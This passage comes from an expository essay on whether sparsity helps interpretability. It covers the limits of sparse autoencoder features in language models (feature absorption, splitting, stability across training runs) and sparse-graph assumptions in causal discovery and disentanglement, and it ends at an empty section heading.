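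Each of these features would have a clear meaning, but no later layer uses "giraffe". The drawing layers run geometric procedures on furriness and size. If an experimenter set the fifty numbers to values that suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data had never contained one. The dictionary of animals misses this ability because it describes the network as a lookup table, like the one for parity, when the network follows a more general rule.

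The thought experiment also suggests that this failure is systematic. Good summary variables can usually vary independently and all be nonzero at once, as temperature and volume can for a gas, so a few of them can describe a very large number of situations. A sparsity penalty discourages variables of this kind.

Defenders reply that a language model differs from the animal-drawing network because it can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. If every task had its own dimensions, the model would need separate ones for the height of the animal in a drawing, the mood of a Latin verb, the position in a piece of Rust code and the politics of an op-ed. It has too few dimensions for this, and most would be wasted because these things almost never occur together, so it reuses the same dimensions for different tasks. On this view, the aim is a code that is sparse across tasks but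 may be dense within each one. The fifty drawing variables could all be active together during drawing and still be sparse overall, because drawing is rare.

An autoencoder might find such a code because its dictionary is limited in size. With 1,000 tasks of fifty variables each, a code that is dense within each task needs 50,000 features, while a code with 1,000 highly specific features per task needs a million. A dictionary of 100,000 features can hold only the dense code.

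This seems right about language models, but it makes the result depend on the researcher's choices. A dictionary of 34 million features is large enough to include giraffes, and an autoencoder that allows only 32 active features per token cannot represent fifty variables that are all active at once. The same network could therefore seem to use animals or attributes depending on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity constraint.

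### A network that uses both animals and attributes

Bushnaq describes a later version of the example in which no dictionary is right. A language model has a thousand animal features in a fifty-dimensional space, and fifty attributes such as furriness and size span the same space. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read an attribute, for example to infer that a furry animal may trigger allergies. So both the animals and the attributes are features of the model.

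The animal features alone already add up to the full activation vector, and so do the attribute features. A dictionary that gave both sets their correct values would therefore produce a vector twice as large as the real one. Halving all the values would fix the sum, but the circuit for elephant facts would then get half its input from the elephant feature and the other half from fifty attribute features. A circuit that reads size would have connections to a thousand animal features. Every circuit would look complicated, even though each one reads a single direction in the network itself.

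The commenter chanind objected that an elephant in this model is just a sum of attributes, so the attributes are the basic units and a good dictionary should find those. Adam Newgas agreed, and imagined fine-tuning the model on the Scrabble score of each animal's name. The old circuit for "afraid of mice" would still check for "grey and big and mammal", while new circuits would also check for a high Scrabble score, so no single elephant feature would be common to both.

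Bushnaq, in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, called this a good example of something to watch out for, but answered that the case doesn't depend on animals being nothing but attributes. The model could use fifty dimensions for the attributes and fifty more for arbitrary labels. Bushnaq also argued that describing every circuit in terms of attributes would be hard to follow, for the same reason that describing it in terms of neurons is. This reply is convincing about the causal graph, but Bushnaq only guesses that it is very common for real models to be built this way.

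Other defenders of sparse autoencoders accept the mismatch but consider it tolerable. If the dictionary has "red square" and "red circle" where the network has "red", a researcher can add up the effects of the two features to get the effect of "red". They add that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be a great achievement, even without knowing how it divides them up. Critics reply that the same defense would work for neurons. Neurons reproduce the activations without error, and every feature is some combination of them, but the whole task is to find the right combinations.

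### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

One informal test suggests that autoencoder features reflect what a network has learned and not mostly patterns in the data, because features from a trained network looked much better than features from a randomized one. Researchers randomized the weights of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and trained autoencoders on its MLP layers. Most of the features fired on more than 10 percent of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones fired on a single word, such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the rest, some features fired on related words such as "make", "makes" and "making".

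In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer. In a similar control, they also found that the features were much less interpretable when the transformer's weights were randomized. Automated scores differed less clearly between the trained and randomized transformers, possibly because a feature that fires on one word is very easy to describe.

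Board games allow a stricter test, since the correct concepts are known. Karvonen and coauthors (2024) trained autoencoders on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves, and tried to reconstruct the board from the features. Shi and colleagues report a best score of 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for a randomly initialized one. Linear probes, simple detectors trained with the right answers, reached 0.98. The autoencoders therefore captured some of what the model had learned about the board, but not all of it.

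These controls rule out the simplest version of the objection, in which the features come from the data alone, but they don't rule out cases like the animal-drawing network. That network has to learn its fifty variables before animals form neat clusters in its activations, so randomizing its weights could make the "giraffe" feature disappear too. The controls test whether a feature depends on training, but a feature can depend on training without any later layer using it.

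Another control keeps the trained model and takes away most of the dictionary learning. Korznikov and coauthors froze the dictionary's directions at random values, or froze the encoder, or kept the directions close to where they started, and trained the rest as usual. Shi and colleagues give these results for the restricted autoencoders and the ordinary ones:

| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
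| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute of a concept | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An autoencoder can thus do well on common tests with directions it has hardly learned. The unfrozen parts still learn something, so this is a less serious problem than the same scores from a completely random dictionary would be. In one causal test, however, autoencoders with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Makelov and coauthors used a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and checked whether changing a few features could change the answer as intended.

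Human judgment can be misled too. Bolukbasi and coauthors (2021) showed people the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in BERT, an older language model. People found a pattern in 80 percent of cases for the model's own coordinates and in 82 percent for random directions, compared with 14 percent for random groups of sentences. This weakens the premise that the inputs that activate a unit show what it stands for. It helps to test a description of the unit on new inputs and on inputs that activate it only weakly.

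Zhang and Wang also evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features supplying the largest share of the activation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An average over all features hides this because it gives a feature that hardly ever fires the same weight as one that dominates many inputs. In GPT-2 small, sparser autoencoders had more dominant features in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture. Zhang and Wang therefore question whether a stronger sparsity constraint breaks activations into finer parts. It may mainly suppress the weaker features, so that a few strong ones supply more of the activation.

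### Splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several more specific ones. An apostrophe feature, for example, may become several features for apostrophes in different contexts. The larger dictionary could have found finer distinctions in the network, but splitting can also lower the loss when there are none to find, as the example of the two clouds shows. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and coauthors found that an attribute with only two values, the position of a name in the sentence, was spread over at least ten features. These features fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, and the sets had no recognizable meaning.

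In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing where a more specific one applies. Chanin and coauthors (2025) explain it with two features at right angles, where the specific feature occurs only when the general one does. Suppose the general feature is "begins with S", the specific one is "the word *short*", and each has strength 1 when present. Suppose also that 20 percent of inputs have only the general feature, 10 percent have both, and the rest have neither.

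The correct dictionary has one direction for each feature. Its average L1 penalty is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. An alternative dictionary keeps the direction for "begins with S" but uses the sum of both directions for "short", and its encoder turns off "begins with S" whenever "short" is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If all directions must have length 1, the activation for "short" rises to √2, but the penalty is still only 0.34. The penalty therefore favors a feature that means "begins with S, except in *short*".

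Chanin and coauthors found this case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature detected words beginning with S quite reliably but didn't activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter over the others by more than 6 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), while no other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the "begins with S" direction from the "short" feature before setting it to zero, the effect disappeared. This is good causal evidence, but only for one feature in one dictionary.

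In a broader sweep, average absorption rates reached about 35 percent and rose with both the width and the sparsity of the dictionary. The rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that Chanin and coauthors set by hand, but they suggest that making a code sparser can make its features less faithful to their labels. A benchmark of more than 200 autoencoders showed a similar trade-off. According to Shi and colleagues, widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every architecture, but worsened absorption in all except Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

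Small dictionaries have the opposite problem, called hedging, in which one feature merges several correlated concepts. None of this is evidence against superposition. The absorption example has two features in two dimensions, so it has no superposition, and the sparsity penalty alone causes the error.

### Agreement between training runs

If a sparse code revealed the network's own features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points should find the same features. Leask and coauthors (2025) compared the dictionaries of two such autoencoders, each with 3,072 features. In one dictionary, 94 percent of the features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in the other. This is encouraging, although two features can meet that threshold while pointing about 45 degrees apart.

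Gerasimov and coauthors (2026) examined which features reappear in an independent run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same low-dimensional spaces in every run, so they were not pure noise. Shi and colleagues report their interpretation that the runs recover the same information but divide it into directions differently. If so, a description of one unstable feature may be useless for another run, but a description of the whole space would still apply.

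The training objective also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Braun and coauthors (2024) trained some autoencoders "end to end", judging them only by whether the model's final output stayed the same. The features of these autoencoders should be closer to the model's own, but they changed with each random seed, while those of ordinary autoencoders were stable. Stability is therefore a poor test of whether features belong to the model. Two autoencoders could learn the same "giraffe" feature even if the model represents giraffes with fifty separate attributes.

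### Evidence from interventions

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a feature is to change the feature and observe the output. Such experiments show that the size of a pattern in the activations does not reliably indicate its importance. At one point in a language model, Braun and coauthors found that the direction with the most variance had no function after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features to represent that direction, while an end-to-end autoencoder used two.

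By contrast, Gurnee and coauthors (2026) found that a small part of the activations had a large effect. They chose directions by how strongly each one influences the words a model later produces. Sixteen of these directions could capture only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a concept's vector. Swapping this part for the matching part of another concept's vector put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that the models were proprietary and that they know of no replication. But if the result holds, an autoencoder could explain over 90 percent of the variance and still miss most of what the network uses in this task.

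An intervention can show that a direction affects a network's output without showing whether any later layer uses that direction as a single variable. Suppose "giraffe" stands for a particular setting of fifty variables that the network does use. Adding the giraffe direction will still make the network draw something more like a giraffe, because it changes those fifty variables.

Some researchers who still favor sparse autoencoders now make a more modest claim for them, that they are one unsupervised method among others, good for a first look at unfamiliar activations but likely to divide them in odd ways. An experiment in *StefanHex's Shortform* fits this view. K-means, a standard method that sorts data points into clusters, explains 72 to 87 percent of the variance in a model's activations, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. StefanHex considers this evidence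 neither for nor against autoencoders. It does make explained variance less impressive, because K-means assigns each activation vector to a single cluster, which is as sparse as a code can be, and nobody would assume that the network computes with those clusters.

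## Sparse graphs in the theory of causal models

The idea of causal sparsity comes from causal discovery, a field that tries to infer causes from data, often without experiments. Researchers there have three reasons to favor sparse graphs. Sparsity can serve as a rule for choosing between graphs that fit the data equally well. It can express a belief that most things do not directly affect most others. And a graph with few arrows may be easier for people to understand. Only the third reason is about interpretability, and a graph can have one of these advantages without the others.

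### Structural causal models and the Markov condition

A structural causal model adds random noise to the kind of causal model that describes a neural network. Its rule for each variable Xᵢ is

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the variable's parents and Uᵢ is noise that covers everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another, and the graph contains no loops. An epidemiologist can't look up the rules as one can in a network, and usually has to infer the graph from a table of measurements.

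A correlation between two variables is not enough to determine the causal graph behind it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks could bring babies, babies could attract storks, or a third factor, such as economic development, could affect both. All three graphs can produce exactly the same data on storks and births.

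With three or more variables, a graph can leave traces in the data in the form of conditional independences. X and Z are independent given Y if, for someone who already knows Y, learning X gives no further information about Z. The causal Markov condition says which independences to expect: given its parents, each variable is independent of all other variables except those it affects, directly or indirectly. The joint distribution then splits into one factor for each mechanism:

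P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ).

In the chain X → Y → Z, X and Z are independent given Y. The reversed chain Z → Y → X implies the same independence, so the two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that no test of independence can tell them apart. In the graph X → Y ← Z, where two arrows meet at the "collider" Y, X and Z are instead independent but become dependent given Y, just as two dice are independent until someone reveals their total.

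### From faithfulness to frugality

The Markov condition rules out very little by itself, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences and is therefore compatible with any data. Causal discovery needs a further assumption that excludes unnecessary arrows. *Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023) compares more than ten such assumptions. The table lists the most important ones from strongest to weakest, and each implies all those below it. A graph "fits" if it satisfies the Markov condition.

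| Assumption | What it requires of the true graph |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It fits, and it implies every independence in the data. |
| Unique frugality | It fits, and every other graph that fits has more arrows or is Markov equivalent to it. |
| Frugality | It fits, and no graph that fits has fewer arrows. |
| Pearl-minimality | It fits, and no graph that fits implies all the same independences and others besides. |
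| SGS-minimality | It fits, and no graph made by deleting some of its arrows fits. |
| Markov condition | Every independence it implies holds in the data. |

Neither SGS-minimality nor Pearl-minimality guarantees that a graph has as few arrows as possible. Suppose A and B are independent and T = A + B + noise, so the true graph is A → T ← B. The graph with arrows T → A, T → B and A → B has one more arrow than the true graph, but it satisfies SGS-minimality because deleting any one of its arrows leaves a graph that implies a false independence. Pearl-minimality excludes it, because the true graph implies that A and B are independent and this one implies no independences. In other cases, a graph with more arrows than necessary satisfies Pearl-minimality too.

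Lam notes that each assumption can be read as a rule of method or as a claim about the world. Under the rule of frugality, researchers reject any graph that has more arrows than it needs to fit. The corresponding claim is that the true graph is one of the sparsest that fit. Researchers can follow the rule without believing the claim, but then they have no reason to expect the rule to lead them to the true graph.

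We can't tell from the data whether the claim is true, either. Some data sets have no faithful graph, so an analyst can discover that faithfulness has failed. But there is always a sparsest graph among those that fit the data, so an analyst who assumes frugality will always find an answer, whether or not it is right.

### The sparsest permutation algorithm

*Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (Raskutti and Uhler, 2013) turns this preference into an algorithm. It relies on the fact that the variables of any graph without loops can be ordered so that all arrows point forward.

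1. Choose an order for the variables.
2. For each pair, test whether the two variables are independent given all the others that come before the later one. If they are not, draw an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one.
3. Count the arrows.
4. Repeat this for every possible order and return the graphs with the fewest arrows.

In the example with A, B and T, the order A, B, T gives the graph A → T ← B. A and B have no arrow between them because they are independent, and each has an arrow to T because it is dependent on T given the other. In the order T, A, B, every test shows a dependence, including the test of A and B given T, so the graph has three arrows. The two orders that end with T produce the true graph, and the other four produce graphs with three arrows.

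Raskutti and Uhler prove that the algorithm returns the true graph, up to Markov equivalence, if and only if unique frugality holds, a condition they call the sparsest Markov representation assumption. The search covers every order, including one consistent with the true graph. If every other graph that fits is denser or equivalent, the search therefore returns the true graph or an equivalent one. If a graph that is not equivalent fits with as few arrows or fewer, the search finds that graph too and may return it instead. The theorem gives the exact condition under which preferring sparse graphs works, but it doesn't show that sparse graphs tend to be true.

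The condition is still useful because it is weaker than faithfulness. One of their examples has four variables and the arrows 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 4 and 1 → 4, with strengths that happen to make variables 1 and 2 independent given variable 4. Older methods that rely on faithfulness delete the arrow between 1 and 2 as soon as they find this independence. The sparsest permutation algorithm keeps it, because any order that removes the arrow adds at least two others.

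The theorem assumes that every test gives the right result. With real data, a single error can make the algorithm return the wrong graph. In a chain of four variables, if a test misses one independence between the first and the last, the algorithm returns too many arrows, while an older method still finds the correct connections.

The search is also slow, since n variables have n! orders. Nine variables have 362,880, and *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* (Lam, Andrews and Ramsey, 2022) puts the practical limit at about nine. The paper's algorithms improve one order step by step instead of trying every order. In simulations with linear relations and normally distributed noise, the best algorithm gave accurate results for 100 variables on a laptop.

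The graph with the fewest arrows may not have the fewest parameters, so "simplest graph" is ambiguous, and arrows are not obviously the right thing to count. In a linear model with normal noise, the two criteria agree because each arrow has one coefficient. With discrete variables, they can disagree. A yes/no variable with four yes/no parents needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values, while four yes/no variables with one such parent each need only eight in total, although both cases have four arrows. Lam constructs a five-variable case in which the sparsest graph needs 37 parameters and a denser one that also fits needs 35. Common statistical scores penalize parameters and would rank the denser graph higher.

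### An example in which the sparsest graph is wrong

Let X, u and e be independent normal variables with variance 1, and let

Y = 2X + u,

Z = 3Y − 6X + e.

The true graph has three arrows: X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 2, which raises Z by 6, but the direct effect of X lowers Z by 6. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Z = 3(2X + u) − 6X + e = 3u + e.

X has disappeared, so X and Z are independent. They become dependent given Y, because for a fixed Y a larger X means a smaller u. The collider X → Y ← Z, which has only two arrows, gives the same pattern. The sparsest permutation algorithm finds this graph when it tries the order X, Z, Y, and selects it over the true graph.

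More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake. If Z is normal with variance 10, and Y = 2X + 0.3Z plus independent noise with variance 0.1, the two-arrow graph reproduces the joint distribution of all three variables exactly. It is also faithful to the data, so nothing in them indicates a problem. But the two graphs predict different results for some experiments.

| Intervention | True graph | Two-arrow graph |
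|---|---|---|
| Raise X by 1 | Y rises by 2, Z stays the same | Y rises by 2, Z stays the same |
| Raise Y by 1 | Z rises by 3 | Z stays the same |
| Raise Z by 1 | Y stays the same | Y rises by 0.3 |
| Raise X by 1 and hold Y fixed | Z falls by 6 | Z stays the same |

Someone who experimented only on X would find both graphs correct.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) describes Hesslow's 1976 medical example, which has the same structure. Birth control pills can directly raise the risk of thrombosis. They also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancel, the pill and thrombosis are independent, and the sparsest graph has no arrow between them.

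Lam gives two reasons to take exact cancellations seriously, even though they have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range. With limited data, a near-cancellation can look like an exact one, and earlier work found that this happens often. Some systems also settle into a balance in which effects cancel. A good thermostat, for instance, keeps the indoor temperature nearly independent of the outdoor temperature by running the heating harder on cold days.

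XOR, the building block of the parity chain, causes a different problem. Marx and colleagues consider two fair coins, X and Z, and a result Y, which is their XOR with occasional random flips. Each pair of variables is independent but becomes dependent given the third. Every ordering of the variables therefore produces two arrows into the last one. The algorithm returns three graphs, each with a different variable as the collider, so the result doesn't identify the output. The analyst at least learns that something is wrong, because the graphs are not equivalent.

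### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

A change of circumstances could show that the two-arrow graph is wrong without a deliberate experiment. In the cancellation example, suppose the effect of X on Y rises from 2 to 2.5. In the true model, only the rule for Y changes. But Z is now 1.5X + 3u + e, so the two effects of X on Z no longer cancel and the two-arrow graph stops fitting. Schölkopf and colleagues cite a similar point by Judea Pearl, a founder of the field, that slight changes in conditions across studies destroy accidental independences and preserve structural ones.

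Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which generalizes this idea, is that small changes in a distribution tend to alter only a few factors of the causal factorization. In a non-causal factorization of the same distribution, a change in one real mechanism will usually alter many factors at once.

Their example is altitude and temperature. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, so the distribution of altitudes, P(A), differs between the countries. The physics that makes high places colder is nearly the same in both, so the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, P(T | A), should hardly differ. If one instead uses the distribution of temperatures, P(T), and the distribution of altitude at a given temperature, P(A | T), both may differ between the countries.

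The hypothesis is meant to explain how knowledge can carry over to new conditions, where machine learning systems often fail. A model that stored each mechanism separately could keep most of them and relearn only the few that had changed. Schölkopf and colleagues support the hypothesis mainly with a more general principle, that the mechanisms of a system don't influence or carry information about one another. This principle makes sparse changes plausible but doesn't guarantee them, because a single event, such as a war, can alter many independent mechanisms at once.

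Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, show that if the hypothesis holds, comparing data from several environments can reveal the direction of arrows that independence tests leave open. For each candidate graph, they count how many of its factors differ between each pair of environments. Under their assumptions, which include faithfulness, no graph has a lower count than the true one.

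Let M be the number of Markov equivalent graphs, n the number of environments, and ρ the probability that a given mechanism differs between two environments, assumed here to be the same for every mechanism. The probability that the true graph alone has the lowest count is then at least

1 − M(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))ᵏ,

where k is n/2, rounded down. Three variables with an arrow between each pair have six equivalent graphs. If ρ is 0.5, the bound is 66 percent for 20 environments and 98 percent for 40.

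The formula gives the same result for ρ and 1 − ρ. When ρ is either 5 or 95 percent, it takes about 240 environments to reach 98 percent. "Sparse" therefore overstates what the theorem needs, which is only that mechanisms sometimes change and sometimes don't. The formal version of the hypothesis likewise requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one stays the same, so a change in five of six mechanisms would qualify.

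The empirical evidence for the hypothesis is limited. Perry and colleagues ran simulations in which they chose how many mechanisms would change, so the simulations show what follows from sparse changes but not how common such changes are. They also applied the method to measurements of 11 cellular proteins under nine experimental conditions. Most of the arrows it found agreed with the accepted network, and the literature is unclear about the direction of the rest. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single laboratory data set, in which experimenters created the changes. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is not a fact and is not easy to verify.

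Sparse changes also do not require a sparse graph. In the example with six equivalent graphs, an arrow connects every pair of variables, so each graph is as dense as possible. A change could still affect only one of the three mechanisms.

### Bengio's sparse factor graph

A second claim about sparsity in the world concerns relations between concepts. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) observes that a conscious thought involves only a few of the many things a mind represents. He proposes learning systems in which an attention mechanism picks a few elements from a large internal representation, and training favors representations in which a few elements can form a true or useful statement. For example, it is very hard to predict every pixel of a video of a collapsing pile of blocks, but a few high-level variables may be enough to predict whether the pile will fall off the table.

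The proposal is meant to explain how people reason, plan and communicate with so few concepts at a time. The paper suggests some simple experiments but reports none. It also leaves open how a system should choose what to attend to. If the only goal were accurate prediction, the system could concentrate on facts that are trivial to predict.

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) claims that a sparse factor graph can represent the joint distribution of high-level concepts. A factor graph has one kind of node for variables and another for factors, and each factor describes a dependency between the variables it connects. A single factor connecting all the variables can represent any distribution, but the paper claims that for concepts people can put into words, each factor needs to connect only a few. This would greatly reduce how much a model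 has to learn. A full table of probabilities for ten yes/no concepts has 1,024 entries, whereas nine factors that connect two concepts each have 36 entries in total.

The consciousness prior limits how many concepts are in use at one moment, which resembles activation sparsity. The sparse factor graph limits how many concepts take part in one dependency, which is closer to causal sparsity. However, a factor is causal only if it also specifies which of its variables are causes and which are effects.

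Goyal and Bengio's main evidence comes from language. A sentence usually relates only a few concepts, and the relations in databases of facts often have just two arguments. They make a similar argument for sparse changes, because people can often explain what has changed in one sentence, such as "someone locked the door".

An obvious weakness of this evidence is that sentences have to be short enough for people to follow, so knowledge expressed in them would look sparse even if the world were not. Goyal and Bengio partly allow for this by limiting their claim to what people can verbalize, which excludes intuitive skills such as riding a bicycle. But then the claim gives no reason to expect sparse relations in the rest of what a person or a network has learned.

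They also note that people invent new words when they can't explain a change simply with the existing ones. This suggests that sparsity depends on the choice of variables. In an image of a room, turning off the light changes nearly every pixel but only one variable in a description that includes the light switch. So the hypothesis is that the world is sparse in some set of variables, which a learner still has to find.

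### Few causes as a help to the reader

We can't tell from a rule for choosing graphs or a belief about the world whether people will understand the resulting graph. Lam cites psychological experiments, including work by Bonawitz and Lombrozo, which found that people judge the simplicity of a causal explanation by the number of causes in it. This supports the idea that a graph with few arrows seems simple, but it doesn't show that reading one helps people predict what the system will do, which is closer to what interpretability researchers mean by understanding.

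In the cancellation example, the two-arrow graph is surely easier to understand, because the reader only has to remember that Y has two causes. But anyone who relied on it would wrongly predict the results of three of the four interventions in the table. The true graph is harder to read because it includes two effects that cancel, and any correct explanation of Z must include that cancellation.

The share of possible arrows that exist also doesn't determine how many arrows a reader has to deal with. If each variable in a graph of a million has three parents, the graph has three million arrows, even though these are only a few in every million possible. A graph of five variables with all ten possible arrows is as dense as it can be, but most people could learn it in an afternoon.

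## Finding hidden variables by assuming a sparse causal graph

Causal discovery starts from a table whose columns are the variables, but a camera or a layer of a neural network outputs only a long list of numbers in which the interesting variables are hidden. *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021) gives the example of CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. One image has 720,000 numbers, and the next value of a pixel can depend on many of them. But four variables, the positions and velocities of the cart and pole, are enough to explain the motion, and each depends on only a few others. The same system therefore has a dense causal graph when the variables are pixels and a sparse one when they are these positions and velocities.

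Causal representation learning aims to learn the variables and their graph together. One method fits models of hidden variables to the data and, among those that fit equally well, selects the one whose graph has the fewest arrows. This extends frugality from the choice of a graph to the choice of variables. The method penalizes arrows rather than activity, so all the variables may be nonzero all the time.

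### Two hidden variables and a rotation

Suppose two hidden variables each depend only on their own past:

z₁(t) = 0.9 z₁(t − 1) + noise,

z₂(t) = 0.5 z₂(t − 1) + noise.

The noise terms are independent and normal, with equal variance. The graph has two arrows, one from each variable's past to its present. An observer who sees only mixtures of the two could also describe the process with the variables u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. Substituting gives

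u(t) = 0.7 u(t − 1) + 0.2 v(t − 1) + noise,

v(t) = 0.2 u(t − 1) + 0.7 v(t − 1) + noise.

The new noise terms are also independent and have the same variance as the old ones, so the two descriptions fit the data equally well. But the second description needs four arrows, so a penalty on arrows selects z₁ and z₂.

After a rotation by any angle θ, the coefficient between the two variables has size 0.2 sin 2θ. It is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the variables just swap places or change sign. Any other rotation, however small, therefore doubles the number of arrows, although a rotation by 5 degrees produces coefficients of only 0.035, which are easy to miss in a small data set.

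If both coefficients are 0.9, each rotated variable still depends only on its own past, with coefficient 0.9, whatever the angle. The graph therefore always has two arrows, and we cannot distinguish the original variables from the rotated ones, however much data we have.

### When the sparsest variables are the wrong ones

The same arithmetic can also lead the method to select the wrong variables. Let u and v be the temperatures of two adjoining rooms, measured relative to the temperature outdoors. Every hour, each temperature becomes 70 percent of its previous value plus 20 percent of the other room's previous value. The graph of the two room temperatures now has four arrows, while the graph of their average and difference has two. A penalty on arrows therefore selects the average and the difference. These are convenient for forecasting, but opening a window in one room changes both.

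*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2026) shows that this can happen with any number of variables if the coefficient table is symmetric and the noise is normal with equal variance. For example, ten rooms that all exchange heat with one another have 100 arrows, counting each room's effect on itself, but there is always a rotation of the variables that leaves only ten. A theorem that guarantees recovery of the true variables has to exclude such cases.

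### What the theorem assumes

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, proved the first version of such a theorem, and the 2026 paper generalizes it. In both, the observations at time t are

x(t) = f(z(t)) + noise,

where z(t) is the list of hidden variables. The function f can be highly nonlinear, but it must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so there can't be more hidden variables than observed numbers. Each hidden variable depends on some of the earlier hidden variables and on some observed "actions", such as the commands sent to a robot. Given the past, the hidden variables at one moment are independent, which means that none affects another within the same time step. The number of hidden variables is known.

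The theorem compares the true model with a learned model that exactly reproduces the distribution of the observations. Under a further assumption, called sufficient influence, the learned graph must contain every arrow of the true graph, up to a renumbering of the variables. The learned graph therefore cannot have fewer arrows than the true one, and if it has no more, the two graphs must be the same up to that renumbering.

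Sufficient influence requires the arrows' strengths to vary enough, and independently enough, from one situation to another. Constant coefficients don't meet this requirement when the graph has two or more arrows between hidden variables, so the theorem covers neither the rooms nor the process with coefficients 0.9 and 0.5. The requirement is met, for example, by a process in which each variable's coefficient depends on that variable's value two steps earlier.

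A process that fails the test may still be solvable. Lachapelle and colleagues credit Tong and coauthors with proving in 1990 that, in linear mixtures of variables that don't affect one another, the variables can be identified from their time dependence. That proof covers 0.9 and 0.5, but it assumes that the variables don't interact, and the rooms do.

*Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) says the variability assumptions play a role similar to faithfulness in causal discovery. Both exclude coincidences that would make a wrong graph look right. In 2021, Lachapelle and colleagues conjectured that realistic processes are complex enough to satisfy the variability assumptions. That may be true of most processes, but exceptions are not hard to find. Heat exchange, for example, is close to linear. The assumptions are also difficult to check because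 they concern the true hidden variables.

Observed actions can help identify the hidden variables. Suppose each room has a heater, and the observer knows when each heater is on and how high. Each heater directly affects one room, but it affects both the average and the difference. One version of the theorem counts only the arrows from actions. There are two such arrows for the rooms and four for the average and difference, so minimizing the count correctly selects the rooms. This version also works with constant effects when each action affects a single variable. Counting all the arrows would not distinguish the two descriptions, because each has six in total.

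### Complete and partial disentanglement

When the theorem applies in full, it identifies the hidden variables "up to permutation", which means that each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable and the order is arbitrary. Lachapelle and colleagues call this complete disentanglement. For example, a learned variable might be a ball's position, its position with the sign reversed, or the cube of its position. A person still has to find out which learned variable represents the ball's position.

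Whether the learned variables are disentangled depends on the pattern of arrows in the causal graph. The learned version of variable i can contain a trace of variable j only if j has every arrow that i has, so that j shares all of i's causes, effects and actions. The graph criterion for complete disentanglement is that, in every pair of variables, each has an arrow that the other lacks.

The paper's example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. Only the images and the robot's remote control are observed. The hidden variables are the horizontal positions of the three objects, and each depends on its own past. The tree also affects the robot and the ball, because they can bump into it, and the robot affects the ball by running into it. This graph meets the criterion even without the remote control.

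Suppose the robot starts following the ball, which adds an arrow from the ball to the robot. The robot and the ball then have the same causes and effects among the hidden variables. Without the remote control, the theorem still separates the tree from the other two, but each of the other two learned variables may mix the positions of the robot and the ball. This result is called partial disentanglement. Observing the remote control gives the robot an arrow that the ball lacks. The learned robot variable then must not depend on the ball's position, but the learned ball variable may still depend partly on the robot's position.

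Partial disentanglement may often be good enough for interpretation. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien note that one can typically separate an object's position from the positions of other objects, but can't identify the axes in which to express it. If we know that two learned variables together give the ball's position, not knowing which way the axes point matters much less than having the ball's position mixed with the robot's.

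The criterion depends more on the variables having different patterns of arrows than on the graph being sparse. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that it holds whenever every variable depends on its own past and no two variables directly affect each other in both directions. Ten variables can meet these conditions with 55 of the 100 possible arrows. A graph with very few arrows can fail the criterion because some variables have no arrows that distinguish them from the others.

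### Simulations

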